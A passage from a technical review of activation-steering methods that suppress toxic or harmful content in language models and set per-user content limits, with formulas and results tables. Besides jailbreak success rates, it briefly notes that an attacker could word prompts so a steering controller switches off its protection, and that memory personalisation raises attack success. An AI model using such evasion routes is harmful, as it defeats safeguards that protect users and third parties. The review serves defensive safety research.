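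One demonstration treated bananas as the unwanted content. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, a model with plain vector addition wrote about programming. With DSAS it continued the story, even at twice the strength. Given a prompt about a monkey's favourite food, DSAS removed the bananas with all three edits tested. One edit replaced them with cheese and another with apples, but the third produced nonsense about numbered files, so a good gate doesn't make up for a bad edit.

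If a probe can't separate the two kinds of text, its output stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, since the method then falls back on ordinary steering. But ordinary steering damages harmless answers, so a developer who wants to preserve them should skip layers where the probe is inaccurate. The banana experiment steered only layers where the probe's accuracy was above 75 per cent.

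### Choosing which entries to edit

DSAS changes the size of the push but still applies the whole steering vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that this edits too much. Some entries of the activation carry little information about the unwanted content, and others may already have values typical of harmless text. Their method adds two masks, which are lists of zeros and ones:

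h′ = h + α g(h) (s ⊙ p(h) ⊙ v)

Here v points towards the wanted kind of text, α is the overall strength, g is a gate such as CAST's or DSAS's, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An entry changes only if both masks are 1.

The mask p depends on the current activation. For each entry, the developer computes the mean and variance of its values over unwanted texts and over wanted texts, and models each set of values as a Gaussian, or bell curve. The mask is 1 if the entry's current value is more likely under the unwanted curve, and 0 otherwise. For example, if an entry averages 2 in toxic texts and 0 in others, with equal spread, the boundary is at 1, so the method edits a value of 1.4 and leaves 0.6 unchanged.

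Unequal spreads can cause very low values to be treated as toxic. If the toxic values had a standard deviation of 2 and the others a standard deviation of 1, any value below about −2.6 would also count as toxic, because the wider curve is higher in both tails. The edit would then push that value even lower. Such values should be rare, but a developer could prevent this by checking which side of the harmless mean the value is on.

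The mask s is fixed in advance. It keeps an entry only if the entry's AUC for telling the two kinds of text apart differs from 0.5 by more than seven standard errors. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUC must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 32 of each, as in the DSAS experiments, seven standard errors come to 0.51, so no entry could pass even if it separated the texts perfectly. A developer with so little data would have to relax the rule or use p alone.

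Fereidouni and colleagues tested two models on toxicity and on removing seven concepts, including football, babies and churches. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a text referred to the concept. The limits on lost capability were again 5 per cent for perplexity and 3 per cent for MMLU, here measured by the probability of the correct answer:

| Method | Toxic texts, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic texts, Qwen 3 1.7B | Concept score left, Gemma | Concept score left, Qwen |
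|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53% | 59% |

Most of the improvement came from p. On Gemma with DSAS, p alone lowered toxicity to 1.26 per cent. Suppressing a subject worked less well. Even the best combination left about half of the unsteered concept score, so a user who never wanted to read about babies would still see them mentioned fairly often.

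### Limiting how far the push can go

To keep strong pushes from breaking the text, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the largest strength α that keeps the activation within the normal range for the wanted behaviour:

D(h + αv) ≤ ε

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point is from the average of the wanted examples, allowing for correlations between directions. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of the wanted examples' distances. Distances in thousands of dimensions are unreliable, so the researchers calculate D using the principal components that explain 40 per cent of the variance.

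Squaring both sides turns the condition into a quadratic, aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, and the largest permitted α is its larger root. If the quadratic has no real root, pushing along v never brings the activation into the normal range. The method then uses −b/2a, which brings the activation as close to that range as possible.

Suppose peaceful texts have violence scores with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit is two standard deviations, so the normal range is −0.7 to 1.3. Pushing as far as the limit allows takes a violent passage from 3 to −0.7, but it also takes a harmless passage from 0.2 to −0.7. The method therefore limits the damage from each push but still changes harmless text. For suppression, the smaller root seems a better choice, replaced by zero when it is negative. The violent passage would then stop at 1.3 and the harmless one would stay at 0.2, as with a cap.

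Vogels and colleagues tested six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In open-ended writing, they steered three behaviours: hallucination, a preference for immediate rewards, and refusal. Their score is the share of wrong answers that steering corrected, or a negative number if it spoiled more answers than it corrected. In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.55 across the models and behaviours, and plain addition averaged 0.32. Their average perplexities were 4.7 and 4.3, respectively.

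On refusal alone, the method had almost no advantage over plain addition (0.86 versus 0.84), and plain addition produced more fluent text. In the paper's example from this task, steering makes Gemma *answer* a request for help getting amphetamines from a doctor. The tests are therefore better evidence that the method controls a model without garbling its text than that it suppresses unwanted content.

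The comparison included MERA, an earlier method, with the strength

α = max(0, (λ − v·h) / ‖v‖²)

This raises a low score v·h to exactly λ, so it is the same edit as Lu and colleagues' floor on the Assistant Axis. That floor preserved capability, but MERA reduced some of Gemma's answers to repeated fragments. The likely reason is that Vogels and colleagues set λ using a collection of spam text messages and kept it for every task, whereas Lu and colleagues set their limit from the model's own answers, scored along the direction they were steering. MERA might have done much better with a separate limit for each task.

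### A small network that sets the strength

*Guiding Giants* replaces the formula for the strength with a trained controller network. Its method, Weighted Activation Steering, adds a refusal direction r at every layer l:

hₗ′ = hₗ + α s wₗ r

The controller reads the activations at the last token of the prompt in the last third of the layers. It outputs an overall strength s for the prompt and a weight wₗ between 0 and 1 for each layer, while α is fixed at 2. The direction r is the average of the model's output vectors for phrases such as "I cannot" minus the average for phrases such as "Sure", scaled to length one, so computing it doesn't require contrast pairs.

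Training pushes s towards 1 on harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset and towards 0 on ordinary requests from Alpaca. The layer weights wₗ have no target of their own. According to the paper, they learn indirectly because they share a hidden layer with s. But under the paper's stated loss, the final weights that produce wₗ receive no gradient and would keep their random starting values. The average layer weight, 0.509, is about what an untrained output would give.

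The pattern of weights still mattered. Setting every weight wₗ to 0.5 lowered the refusal rate on ToxicChat, a set of toxic prompts from real users, from 93.0 to 71.8 per cent. Training several controllers from different random starts would show whether they consistently learn a similar pattern or whether this one arose by chance.

With the full controller, refusals on ToxicChat rose from 32 to 93 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 95 per cent for Mistral 7B. Refusals of jailbreak prompts rose from 12 to 79 per cent for Llama and from 14 to 82 per cent for Mistral. Llama's MMLU score fell from 63.0 to 60.8, and Mistral's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 69.8 to 65.4. The paper calls the effect on general ability minimal, which understates the drop for Mistral.

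Raising the overall strength α from 2 to 4 increased Llama's refusals on ToxicChat by only two points, but the steered model's win rate against the original on ordinary requests fell from 49.8 to 42.1 per cent. If s were zero for harmless prompts, α would make no difference to them. When a graded gate gives them even a small nonzero s, raising α steers them more, so a developer has to test the gate and α together.

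The controller also sets s once, before the answer begins, so it would probably miss violence that appears only in the answer, as with the question about historical revolutions. *Guiding Giants* acknowledges that an attacker could also word a harmful prompt so that the controller outputs a low s and switches off the protection.

### A matrix that maps harmless activations to zero

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, combine the gate and the steering vector in a single matrix Δ:

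h′ = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts, which leaves the activation unchanged, and equal to a refusal direction r for harmful ones. They get both properties in five steps:

1. Run many harmless prompts through the model and put their last-token activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Find every direction u at right angles to all the columns, so that u·h = 0 for each harmless activation h. These directions form the null space of H. Since uᵀHHᵀu = ‖Hᵀu‖², which is zero only when every u·h is zero, they are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero. HHᵀ stays the same size however many prompts there are, which keeps the calculation manageable.
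3. Put these eigenvectors, each of length one, into a matrix U and form P = UUᵀ. Multiplying by P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so Ph = 0 for every harmless activation in H.
4. Write Δ as WP. Then Δh = W(Ph) = 0 for all those activations, whatever W is.
5. Choose W so that WPh is as close as possible to r for a set of harmful prompts. This is a least-squares problem with a penalty on large values, and it has an exact solution.

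If activations have entries for topic, violence and refusal, and all the harmless ones look like (4, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 0), P removes the topic entry and keeps the other two. If harmful prompts are at (2, 3, 0) and r is (0, 0, 1), W can divide the violence entry by 3 and put the result in the refusal entry. A prompt with a violence entry of 3 then gets a push of r, one with 1.5 gets half of that, and one with 6 gets twice as much. But a prompt with a violence entry of −3 gets −r, which pushes it away from refusal, because reversing the input of a matrix reverses its output.

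In practice, there is probably no direction in which all the harmless activations are exactly zero, because Sheng and colleagues used nearly 15,000 harmless prompts and an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 entries. The researchers therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero, typically the smallest 60 per cent. As a result, harmless prompts get a small push instead of none.

The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in H. A harmless prompt unlike them may have a large component in the supposed null space, and W will turn that component into a push. The more the component resembles the corresponding part of harmful activations, the closer the push will be to one that produces a refusal.

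To test this, Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the harmless training data. Accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems stayed at 84 per cent for Llama but fell from 95 to 91 for Qwen and from 79 to 78 for Gemma. The remaining prompts still covered mathematics well by the researchers' measure, which fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

The arithmetic result is reassuring, but arithmetic has little in common with harmful requests. XSTest is a harder test because its questions are safe but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The share of these questions that the models answered fell by one to three percentage points. XSTest doesn't cover unfamiliar subjects, though, and the drop might be larger for crime fiction or questions in another language if the harmless set contained no examples of them.

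The main tests used seven kinds of jailbreak built on 100 harmful questions. Utility is the average of four scores: XSTest, general helpfulness and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Attacks resisted, unsteered | With AlphaSteer | With r always added | Utility, unsteered | With AlphaSteer | With r always added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 | 67.3 | 29.1 |
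| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 77.6 | 75.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 63.8 | 62.4 | 2.4 |

AlphaSteer protects slightly less but preserves nearly all of the model's usefulness. When attackers could see the steering and optimise their prompts against it, Llama steered with AlphaSteer resisted 95.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 79.5 per cent when r was always added.

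However, the model's behaviour can change abruptly even when the steering strength changes gradually. On Llama, an attack that scrambles the text of the request failed in 2 per cent of attempts at λ = 0.4, 49 per cent at 0.45 and 99 per cent at 0.5. The later layers evidently turn a gradual change in the activation into an abrupt switch between answering and refusing. Grading the strength may be more useful for milder content, where there is no such obvious switch, but these experiments don't test that.

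### What the developer has to fit

The methods differ greatly in how much they need besides a steering direction:

| Method | What the developer fits | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| DSAS | one linear probe per layer | 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences |
| GAPS | a mean and variance per entry for each kind of text, plus the fixed mask | 700 of each kind for concepts |
| In-Distribution Steering | an average, a covariance matrix and principal components per layer | prompts sorted by how the model behaves |
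| Weighted Activation Steering | a controller network | harmful and ordinary prompts |
| AlphaSteer | one matrix per steered layer | nearly 15,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a DSAS probe has 4,097 parameters, an AlphaSteer matrix has about 17 million, and the controller has about 42 million in total. Even the larger ones are quick to fit. AlphaSteer took 90 seconds, while fine-tuning the same model to refuse took 20 minutes on the same amount of data and scored worse on both safety and utility.

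### Comparing graded and yes-or-no gates

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST and AlphaSteer themselves, using the capability limits described above. These are the toxicity scores, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Plain addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
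| Plain addition with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS had the lowest toxicity on all three models. But on Gemma, plain addition with no gate reduced toxicity more than either CAST or AlphaSteer, which suggests that the choice of edit mattered at least as much as the gate. On the larger Qwen, CAST's toxicity was within 1.3 points of DSAS's, and its MMLU accuracy was 74.3 per cent, compared with 74.2 before steering and 73.0 with DSAS. AlphaSteer was designed for refusing harmful requests, so this test was outside its intended task.

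In the GAPS experiments, a different team compared CAST and DSAS using the same mean-difference vector, and the two performed almost equally well. DSAS was slightly better on toxicity with Gemma and slightly worse with Qwen, and the concept scores were within about three points of each other. These results weakly support the idea that a graded gate (DSAS) works better than a well-placed cut-off (CAST).

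CAST's results also vary widely between papers. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST mistook mathematics problems for harmful prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on GSM8K. In *Guiding Giants*, the same model with CAST scored 75.4 per cent, only 2.2 points below its unsteered score. The results probably differ because the two teams set up CAST's condition differently. A developer should therefore tune a simple gate on their own prompts before replacing it with a more complicated one.

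## Setting different limits for different users

The gates and strengths described so far depend only on the text, so two people who send the same prompt get the same edit. But a historian and a reader who can't stand accounts of massacres need different answers to the same question about revolutions. An operator can provide them fairly easily by storing a direction for each content category and a few settings for each user. Deciding which limits users should control is harder, and so is showing that the answers suit each user rather than being milder for everyone.

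### Why one standard fits badly

People disagree about harm even when they read the same text. For *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments, 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, equivalent to one rating per person per prompt. The prompts focus on borderline cases, so the benchmark is better for studying how people disagree than for estimating how often they would disagree about ordinary requests.

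*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a doctor who is comfortable with graphic medical language and a patient who may not be. A single limit for both would either withhold detail the doctor needs or expose the patient to it. People also object to different kinds of content. One user may tolerate swearing but object strongly to attacks on religious or ethnic groups, while another has the opposite preference.

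The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Advice to skip breakfast is harmless to most people but not to someone recovering from an eating disorder. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, in versions with and without information about the user. They tested six leading models and found that this information raised safety scores by up to 43.2 per cent. Some gain was to be expected, since a model can't allow for circumstances it doesn't know about, but a gain this large suggests that judging an answer without considering who will read it overlooks much of what makes it safe or unsafe.

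*Controllable Safety Alignment* (ICLR 2025) argues that a provider's single standard is too restrictive when social norms vary between cultures and regions. It proposes training a model to follow safety rules written in ordinary language, so that an operator can change the limits by editing the rules. Steering doesn't need that training, but it can only enforce limits for which someone has computed a direction.

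### Limits that users shouldn't control

PENGUIN concerns people's circumstances rather than their preferences, and the person recovering from an eating disorder may want the diet advice. Stated preferences can also work against people in less obvious ways. Someone who finds mental health upsetting could reasonably switch off that category in the personalized method from ICLR 2026, then describe symptoms of depression months later and get an answer with the useful parts toned down.

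Other limits protect people who have no say in the settings. A reader's preference justifies leaving gore out of a history lesson, but not helping the reader harass a neighbour. Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, warns that users could steer models towards hate speech or disinformation, and asks who has the authority to set the boundary. Diaconescu also worries that models fitted to people's political views would become echo chambers. Separate steering directions for particular views could have this effect, though a filter on all political content wouldn't.

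Personalization can weaken safeguards even when nobody asks for looser limits. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested agents that remember earlier conversations and found that personalization raised attack success rates by 15.8 to 243.7 per cent in relative terms. An attack that worked 10 per cent of the time would therefore work about 12 to 34 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the problem to harmless personal history that makes a harmful request look legitimate. One advantage of limiting the profile to a short list of category settings is that it contains no such history.

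It also helps to ask users for their limits instead of inferring them. In *PerMemSafe* (2026), a benchmark where agents must work out personal risks from long interactions, even the strongest agents behaved safely only about half the time.

One way to respect both kinds of limit is to let users tighten the operator's limits but never loosen them. If Mₖ is the highest content score the operator allows for category k, and pₖ is the user's own limit, the cap is

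mₖ = min(Mₖ, pₖ)

If an operator sets a limit of 2 for violence, a user who asks for 0.5 gets 0.5, and a user who asks for 5 gets 2. This cap protects third parties, as far as steering can. It doesn't help a user who has switched off mental health content, so an operator might exempt crisis information from personal limits.

### One direction per category

The machinery for personal limits has three parts: a stored direction for each category, a profile for each user, and a rule for combining them. In the simplest version, the profile is a set of weights:

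```python
profile = {"violence": 1.0, "sexual": 0.0, "politics": 0.5}

edit = sum(w * directions[name] for name, w in profile.items())
h = h - strength * edit
```

A direction for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. Directions for ten categories at one layer therefore take up about 80 kilobytes, and each new user adds only a few numbers. A server that processes several users' prompts together can apply a different edit to each user's activations in the same pass.

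*Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) was an early test of using a separate steering direction for each category of harm. The researchers took harmful questions from CatQA, which has 50 questions in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 write a harmless question on the same topic for each one. For three of the categories, they subtracted the average activation on the harmful questions from the average on the harmless ones and added the difference to the model's activations at one layer.

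They also tried discarding the half of the pairs with the smallest differences, on the theory that the model can't separate harm from topic in those pairs. But a pair can also have a large difference because its two questions are badly matched, and this rule would keep that pair.

Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, developed this work into SafeSteer. In both studies, the researchers also tried replacing the matched harmless questions with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which need not share a topic with the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with coherence on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4:

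| Category | Unsafe answers, either method | Coherence, matched questions | Coherence, ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 2.45 → 1.44 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 2.97 → 1.87 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | 80.0% → 0% | 2.93 → 1.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because each test probably used about 40 questions (all the percentages are multiples of 2.5) and the researchers report results from the layer that worked best. With matched questions, coherence fell so far that some answers were probably safe only because they made little sense.

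Unmatched examples did better here, which is compatible with the earlier argument for matching topics because every test prompt was a harmful request. When a prompt asks how to assault someone, an edit that also pushes the answer off topic does no damage and may even help, but the same edit could ruin an answer to a harmless question, such as one about the French Revolution.

SafeSteer can make a model's answers milder without making it refuse. When a user asked for insults to use on a pale person, the steered model suggested telling the person to get some sunlight, or asking whether they were all right. On Llama 2 7B Chat, which already has extensive safety training, 2.0 to 7.3 per cent of answers were unsafe with SafeSteer, depending on which of the three categories was tested, compared with 2.0 to 31.3 per cent with contrastive activation addition. Helpfulness rose slightly in two categories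 and fell from 3.30 to 3.03 in the third, terrorism and organised crime.

Ghosh and colleagues advise against relying on the method as the only safeguard. They also list fictional storytelling among its typical failures, although one of their reasons for developing it was a character in a crime game.

For personal limits, an operator also needs to know whether each direction affects the other categories. A user who blocks sexual content but accepts violence needs a direction that reduces sexual content and barely changes violent content. In its main results, SafeSteer tests each direction only on its own category. An operator could test every direction on every category, for example by checking whether the direction for sexual content also changes war stories.

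### Combining two categories with soft weights

Many users will want to limit several categories at once. *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* combines them with what it calls soft weights. As PaperNotes describes the method, it first calculates a relevance score for each category k that the user wants to avoid:

aₖ = max(0, γ − dₖ) if the category's gate is open, and 0 otherwise

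Here dₖ is the distance that the gate measures, from the prompt to the category's harmful average, and γ is the distance at which relevance reaches zero. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that add up to 1, and the method then adds the weighted edits to the activation h:

wₖ = aₖ / Σ aⱼ

h′ = h + α Σ wₖ(harmless meanₖ − harmful meanₖ)

Suppose a user wants less violence and less politics, and asks about the execution of Louis XVI. Let γ be 0.5 and α be 1, let both gates be open, and let activations have one entry for violence and one for politics:

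| Category | Distance | Relevance | Weight | Full edit | Weighted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | (−2, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| Politics | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | (0, −2) | (0, −0.5) |

An activation at (3, 2) moves to (1.5, 1.5). The method removes more violence than politics because the prompt is closer to the violent examples. If the distances were 0.29 and 0.30, the weights would be 0.51 and 0.49, whereas a rule that used only the closest category would give politics no weight.

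But dividing by the total has two drawbacks. First, the categories share a fixed amount of steering, so the violence edit shrinks from 2 to 1.5 merely because politics is also relevant. With five equally relevant categories, each would get a fifth of its usual edit. Second, when only one category is relevant, its weight is always 1, whether the prompt is deep among the harmful examples or has only just opened the gate.

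In real models, the directions also overlap. If the violence and politics directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, the politics edit would also reduce the activation along the violence direction, for a total reduction of 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.8. With a negative cosine similarity, each edit would partly undo the other.

The profile determines only which categories enter the sum, so the formula doesn't account for how much a user minds each one. A developer could account for this by multiplying each weighted edit by a personal setting between 0 and 1. In the example, a user who set politics to 0.5 would then get an edit of (−1.5, −0.25).

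PaperNotes reports these results for PCMS, the paper's paired method, on three models. Harmfulness runs from 1 to 5 and utility from 1 to 10:

| Model | Category | Harmfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sexuality | 3.55 → 1.42 | 8.56 → 7.83 |
| Mistral-7B | Politics | 4.05 → 1.88 | 8.77 → 7.94 |
| DeepSeek's Llama model | Violence | 2.87 → 1.62 | 9.05 → 8.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "PI" and violence together | 3.39 → 1.71 | 8.55 → 7.65 |

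"PI" presumably stands for political ideology. Since the lowest possible harmfulness score is 1, PCMS removed 84 per cent of the avoidable harmfulness for sexuality and 70 per cent for the pair. Suppressing the pair lowered utility by 0.90 points, more than the average of 0.56 for single categories on the same model, but not enough to ruin the answers. Because the pair has a single harmfulness score, we can't tell whether both kinds of content fell or mainly one of them. The researchers also tested three categories at once and again found lower harmfulness.

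Human raters scored harmfulness at 1.79 with PCMS and 3.52 without it. They also gave the steered answers 7.67 for utility, close to GPT-4o's average of 7.95 for Llama. This is good evidence that people notice the reduction in harmfulness and still find the answers useful.

The evaluation is weaker evidence of personalization because, as PaperNotes describes it, the raters judged how harmful and useful the answers were, rather than choosing their own limits and judging whether the model kept to them. Every user who avoids violence also gets the same steering direction for violence, so a reader who minds descriptions of wounds but not of battles would need a narrower category with its own examples.

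### When one request involves several harms

An edit that suppresses one category of unwanted content can leave another untouched. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request involving both suicide and firearms. With two existing steering methods, the model offered crisis support but then gave dangerous details about the weapon. With the paper's own method, CAM-Steer, it offered the support and withheld those details.

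CAM-Steer starts by estimating a separate risk for each category. It compares the activation z, scaled to length one, with the average unsafe activation u and the average safe activation s for that category, also scaled to length one:

margin = z·u − z·s

The risk w is 0 if the margin is below a high percentile of the margins of safe examples. Above that point, it rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The method then adds up the categories' safety directions, each multiplied by its risk, and rotates the activation towards the result by the angle

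θ = (largest w) × Σ wₖφₖ / Σ wₖ

where φₖ is the largest rotation allowed for category k. Suppose a request has a risk of 0.9 for privacy violations and 0.3 for financial fraud, with maximum angles of 20 and 40 degrees. The weighted average of the angles is 25 degrees, and multiplying by 0.9 gives a rotation of 22.5 degrees. If the only risk were 0.3 for privacy, the rotation would be just 6 degrees. This is an improvement on the PCMS formula, which would give that borderline prompt the full edit.

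CAM-Steer also weakens each category's edit less than PCMS does when categories occur together. It scales the sum of the directions to length one, so two equally relevant categories whose directions are at right angles each get 71 per cent of the combined push. Under the PCMS formula, each gets 50 per cent of its usual edit.

Wang and colleagues tested prompts with two to five harms on Qwen3-8B. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and these are the percentages in which the defence succeeded:

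| Harms in the prompt | Number of prompts | No steering | SafeSteer | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 83.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 5 | 28 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

CAM-Steer's overall lead over SafeSteer is 1.6 points, or about ten prompts out of 628. CAM-Steer did well to match SafeSteer, which was told the correct categories. But the unsteered model did no worse on requests with more harms, perhaps because such requests are easier to recognise as harmful. The firearm case shows that a partial defence can happen, but these figures are little evidence that it is a common problem.

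A more basic problem is that a steering direction can make results worse for the very category it is meant to suppress. In single-category tests on Llama 3.1 8B, SafeSteer raised the success rate for hate speech from 71.5 to 91.0 per cent but lowered it for sexual content from 88.5 to 75.5 per cent, even though it was given each prompt's category. CAM-Steer reached 90.5 per cent for hate speech and 98.0 per cent for sexual content.

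Wang and colleagues replaced parts of CAM-Steer one at a time to find out which mattered. Using one detector and one direction for all harms lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 5.8 points, depending on the model. Using only the riskiest category's direction lowered it by 0.2 to 2.1 points, and replacing the rotation with addition lowered it by 1.6 to 9.2 points. Each prompt came from a single category, so this is a weak test of combining directions. Still, in these results, using rotation instead of addition mattered at least as much as combining directions.

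The risk scores distinguish categories only moderately well. Averaged over the three models, a prompt that contains a given harm scores higher than one that doesn't 74 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the harm. This is good enough for defending against all seven harms at once, because confusing violence with self-harm still gives some protection. If users set their own limits, the same confusion would suppress content that they had chosen to allow.

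### Individual fit or an average reduction

To test whether steering fits individuals, researchers need data on what particular people like and dislike. The two Delft theses use PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating and in which more than 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI responses from 0 to 100. Both theses are student projects that use one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and automatic toxicity scores, but they cover steering for individuals, which the larger papers mostly leave out.

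Both calculate a user's weight for a category, such as profanity or threats, from the responses that the user rated:

w = Σ dᵢTᵢ / Σ dᵢ, with dᵢ = 1 − ratingᵢ/100

Tᵢ is the automatic score for that category in response i, and dᵢ measures how much the user disliked the response. A user who gives low ratings to profane responses gets a high weight for profanity.

A user who happened to see a lot of profanity also gets a high weight. If someone rates every response 50, with or without swearing, every dᵢ is 0.5 and the weight is simply the average profanity of the responses they saw, even though profanity made no difference to their ratings. Coroi acknowledges that the weights reflect exposure as well as sensitivity. One version of Coroi's method switches off for users with high average weights because they have apparently tolerated more toxic text, although a high weight is supposed to mean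 that a user is sensitive. Comparing each user's ratings of profane and clean responses to the same prompt would give a better measure of sensitivity.

Diaconescu used such weights to combine four activation directions for each user, and compared the result with a single direction computed from everyone's preferences. A third method learned the weights from 26,762 choices between responses. The error below is the distance between the toxicity scores of the model's answer and those of the preferred response. Preference accuracy is how often steering favoured the response the user preferred over the one they rejected, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

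| Method | Reduction in error | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for everyone | 31% | 54.3% |
| Personal weights from ratings | 16% | 59.9% |
| Personal weights learned from choices | 20% | 55.3% |

The shared direction reduced the error most, but the comparison is rough because its figure comes from 100 prompts and the others from 200. Personal weights did better on preference accuracy, which is closer to what a user cares about. But each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the 59.9 per cent is the best result from several strengths. Diaconescu accepts that the differences between methods are within sampling error. After a correction for the number of tests, only the shared direction's reduction in error remained statistically significant.

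Reducing toxicity on average can miss what a particular user wants. In one example, a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal. The unsteered model replied with a question challenging this view, and the response the user preferred had a slightly higher toxicity score. Steering with the shared direction made the model hedge instead, which lowered the toxicity score but moved the answer further from the one the user preferred.

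Coroi's method leaves the activations alone and changes the choice of words. At each step, a small classifier called Detoxify scores the 20 most likely next tokens in six categories of toxicity. The method then lowers the log-probability of each token by

penalty = α Σ w_c T_c

where T_c is the token's score in category c, w_c is the user's weight for it, and α sets the overall strength. This works only where the operator can change token probabilities, and it roughly halves the speed of generation. In one case, the model had quoted a politician's obscenity in full. With the penalty it gave the same facts but blanked out part of the word.

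Three versions of the method reduced the error by 15 to 21 per cent. Coroi then checked whether the reductions were tailored to each user by measuring the cosine similarity between the user's weights and the reductions in the six categories. The median was 0.845, and it was still 0.765 when Coroi paired the reductions with the weights of a randomly chosen other user. Most of the agreement was therefore common to all users, because a few categories account for most of the toxicity. Coroi treats the remaining difference, which was statistically significant (p = 0.0097), as the personal part.

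Even this difference may come from the test prompts rather than from personalized steering, because the prompts are taken from the users' own conversations. Someone who often asks about religion will see more attacks on religious groups, which raises that person's weight for such attacks. The model's unsteered answers to that person's questions will also contain more of them to remove. A method that treated all users alike could therefore produce reductions that match each user's own weights better than another user's. Coroi swapped the weights only when comparing the results. Ruling out this explanation would require generating each answer again with another user's weights.

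PRISM limits what either thesis could find, because it was designed to study helpfulness. The median difference in toxicity between a response a user accepted and one they rejected is only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coroi also trained a classifier to predict the best steering strength for each user and prompt. It was 100 per cent accurate on its training data but only 51 to 63 per cent accurate on new users.

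On this evidence, both methods mostly reduce toxicity on average, though they may also adapt slightly to each user. A better experiment would ask people to set their own limits, then show them answers generated with their own settings, a stranger's and the average, without revealing which was which. If people couldn't pick out the answers made for them, a single well-chosen setting would serve them as well.

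## What suppression costs in general capability

An operator who sets limits like these also needs to know how much steering harms the model's other abilities. Published results range from no measurable loss to text that collapses into repeated words. They differ partly because the methods differ, but also because researchers chose different steering strengths and measured different kinds of loss.

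### Why capability falls

Steering can harm a model's other abilities because the steering direction overlaps with information that harmless tasks use. Suppose a later layer computes a score w·h for some property of the text, such as whether a number counts people, where h is the activation. Steering subtracts cv from h, where v is the steering direction and c is the strength, so the score falls by c(w·v). If w and v have length one and a cosine of 0.05, a strength of 2 lowers the score by 0.1, but a strength of 20 lowers it by 1, which may be enough to change the next word.

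Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suspect that this kind of overlap is the main cause of incoherent text. The residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, including information about facts, places and times, so a vector computed there picks up much that is unrelated to its target. They kept text more coherent by editing only three attention heads, parallel units within an attention step that each collect information from earlier tokens.

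Steering along a direction with no overlap could still do damage if it moved the activations far enough. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured how far steering moved the activations of Qwen3.6-27B. At the highest strengths, adding a fixed vector to every token moved them about 50 standard deviations along a direction for honesty and about 100 along one for compassion. The later layers have presumably never processed activations that extreme.

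Damage also accumulates as the model writes, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If steering gave each token a 0.5 per cent chance of spoiling the answer, a one-token answer would fail 0.5 per cent of the time, but a 300-token answer would fail 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). Real models can sometimes recover from an odd word, but a test with one-letter answers doesn't measure whether they do.

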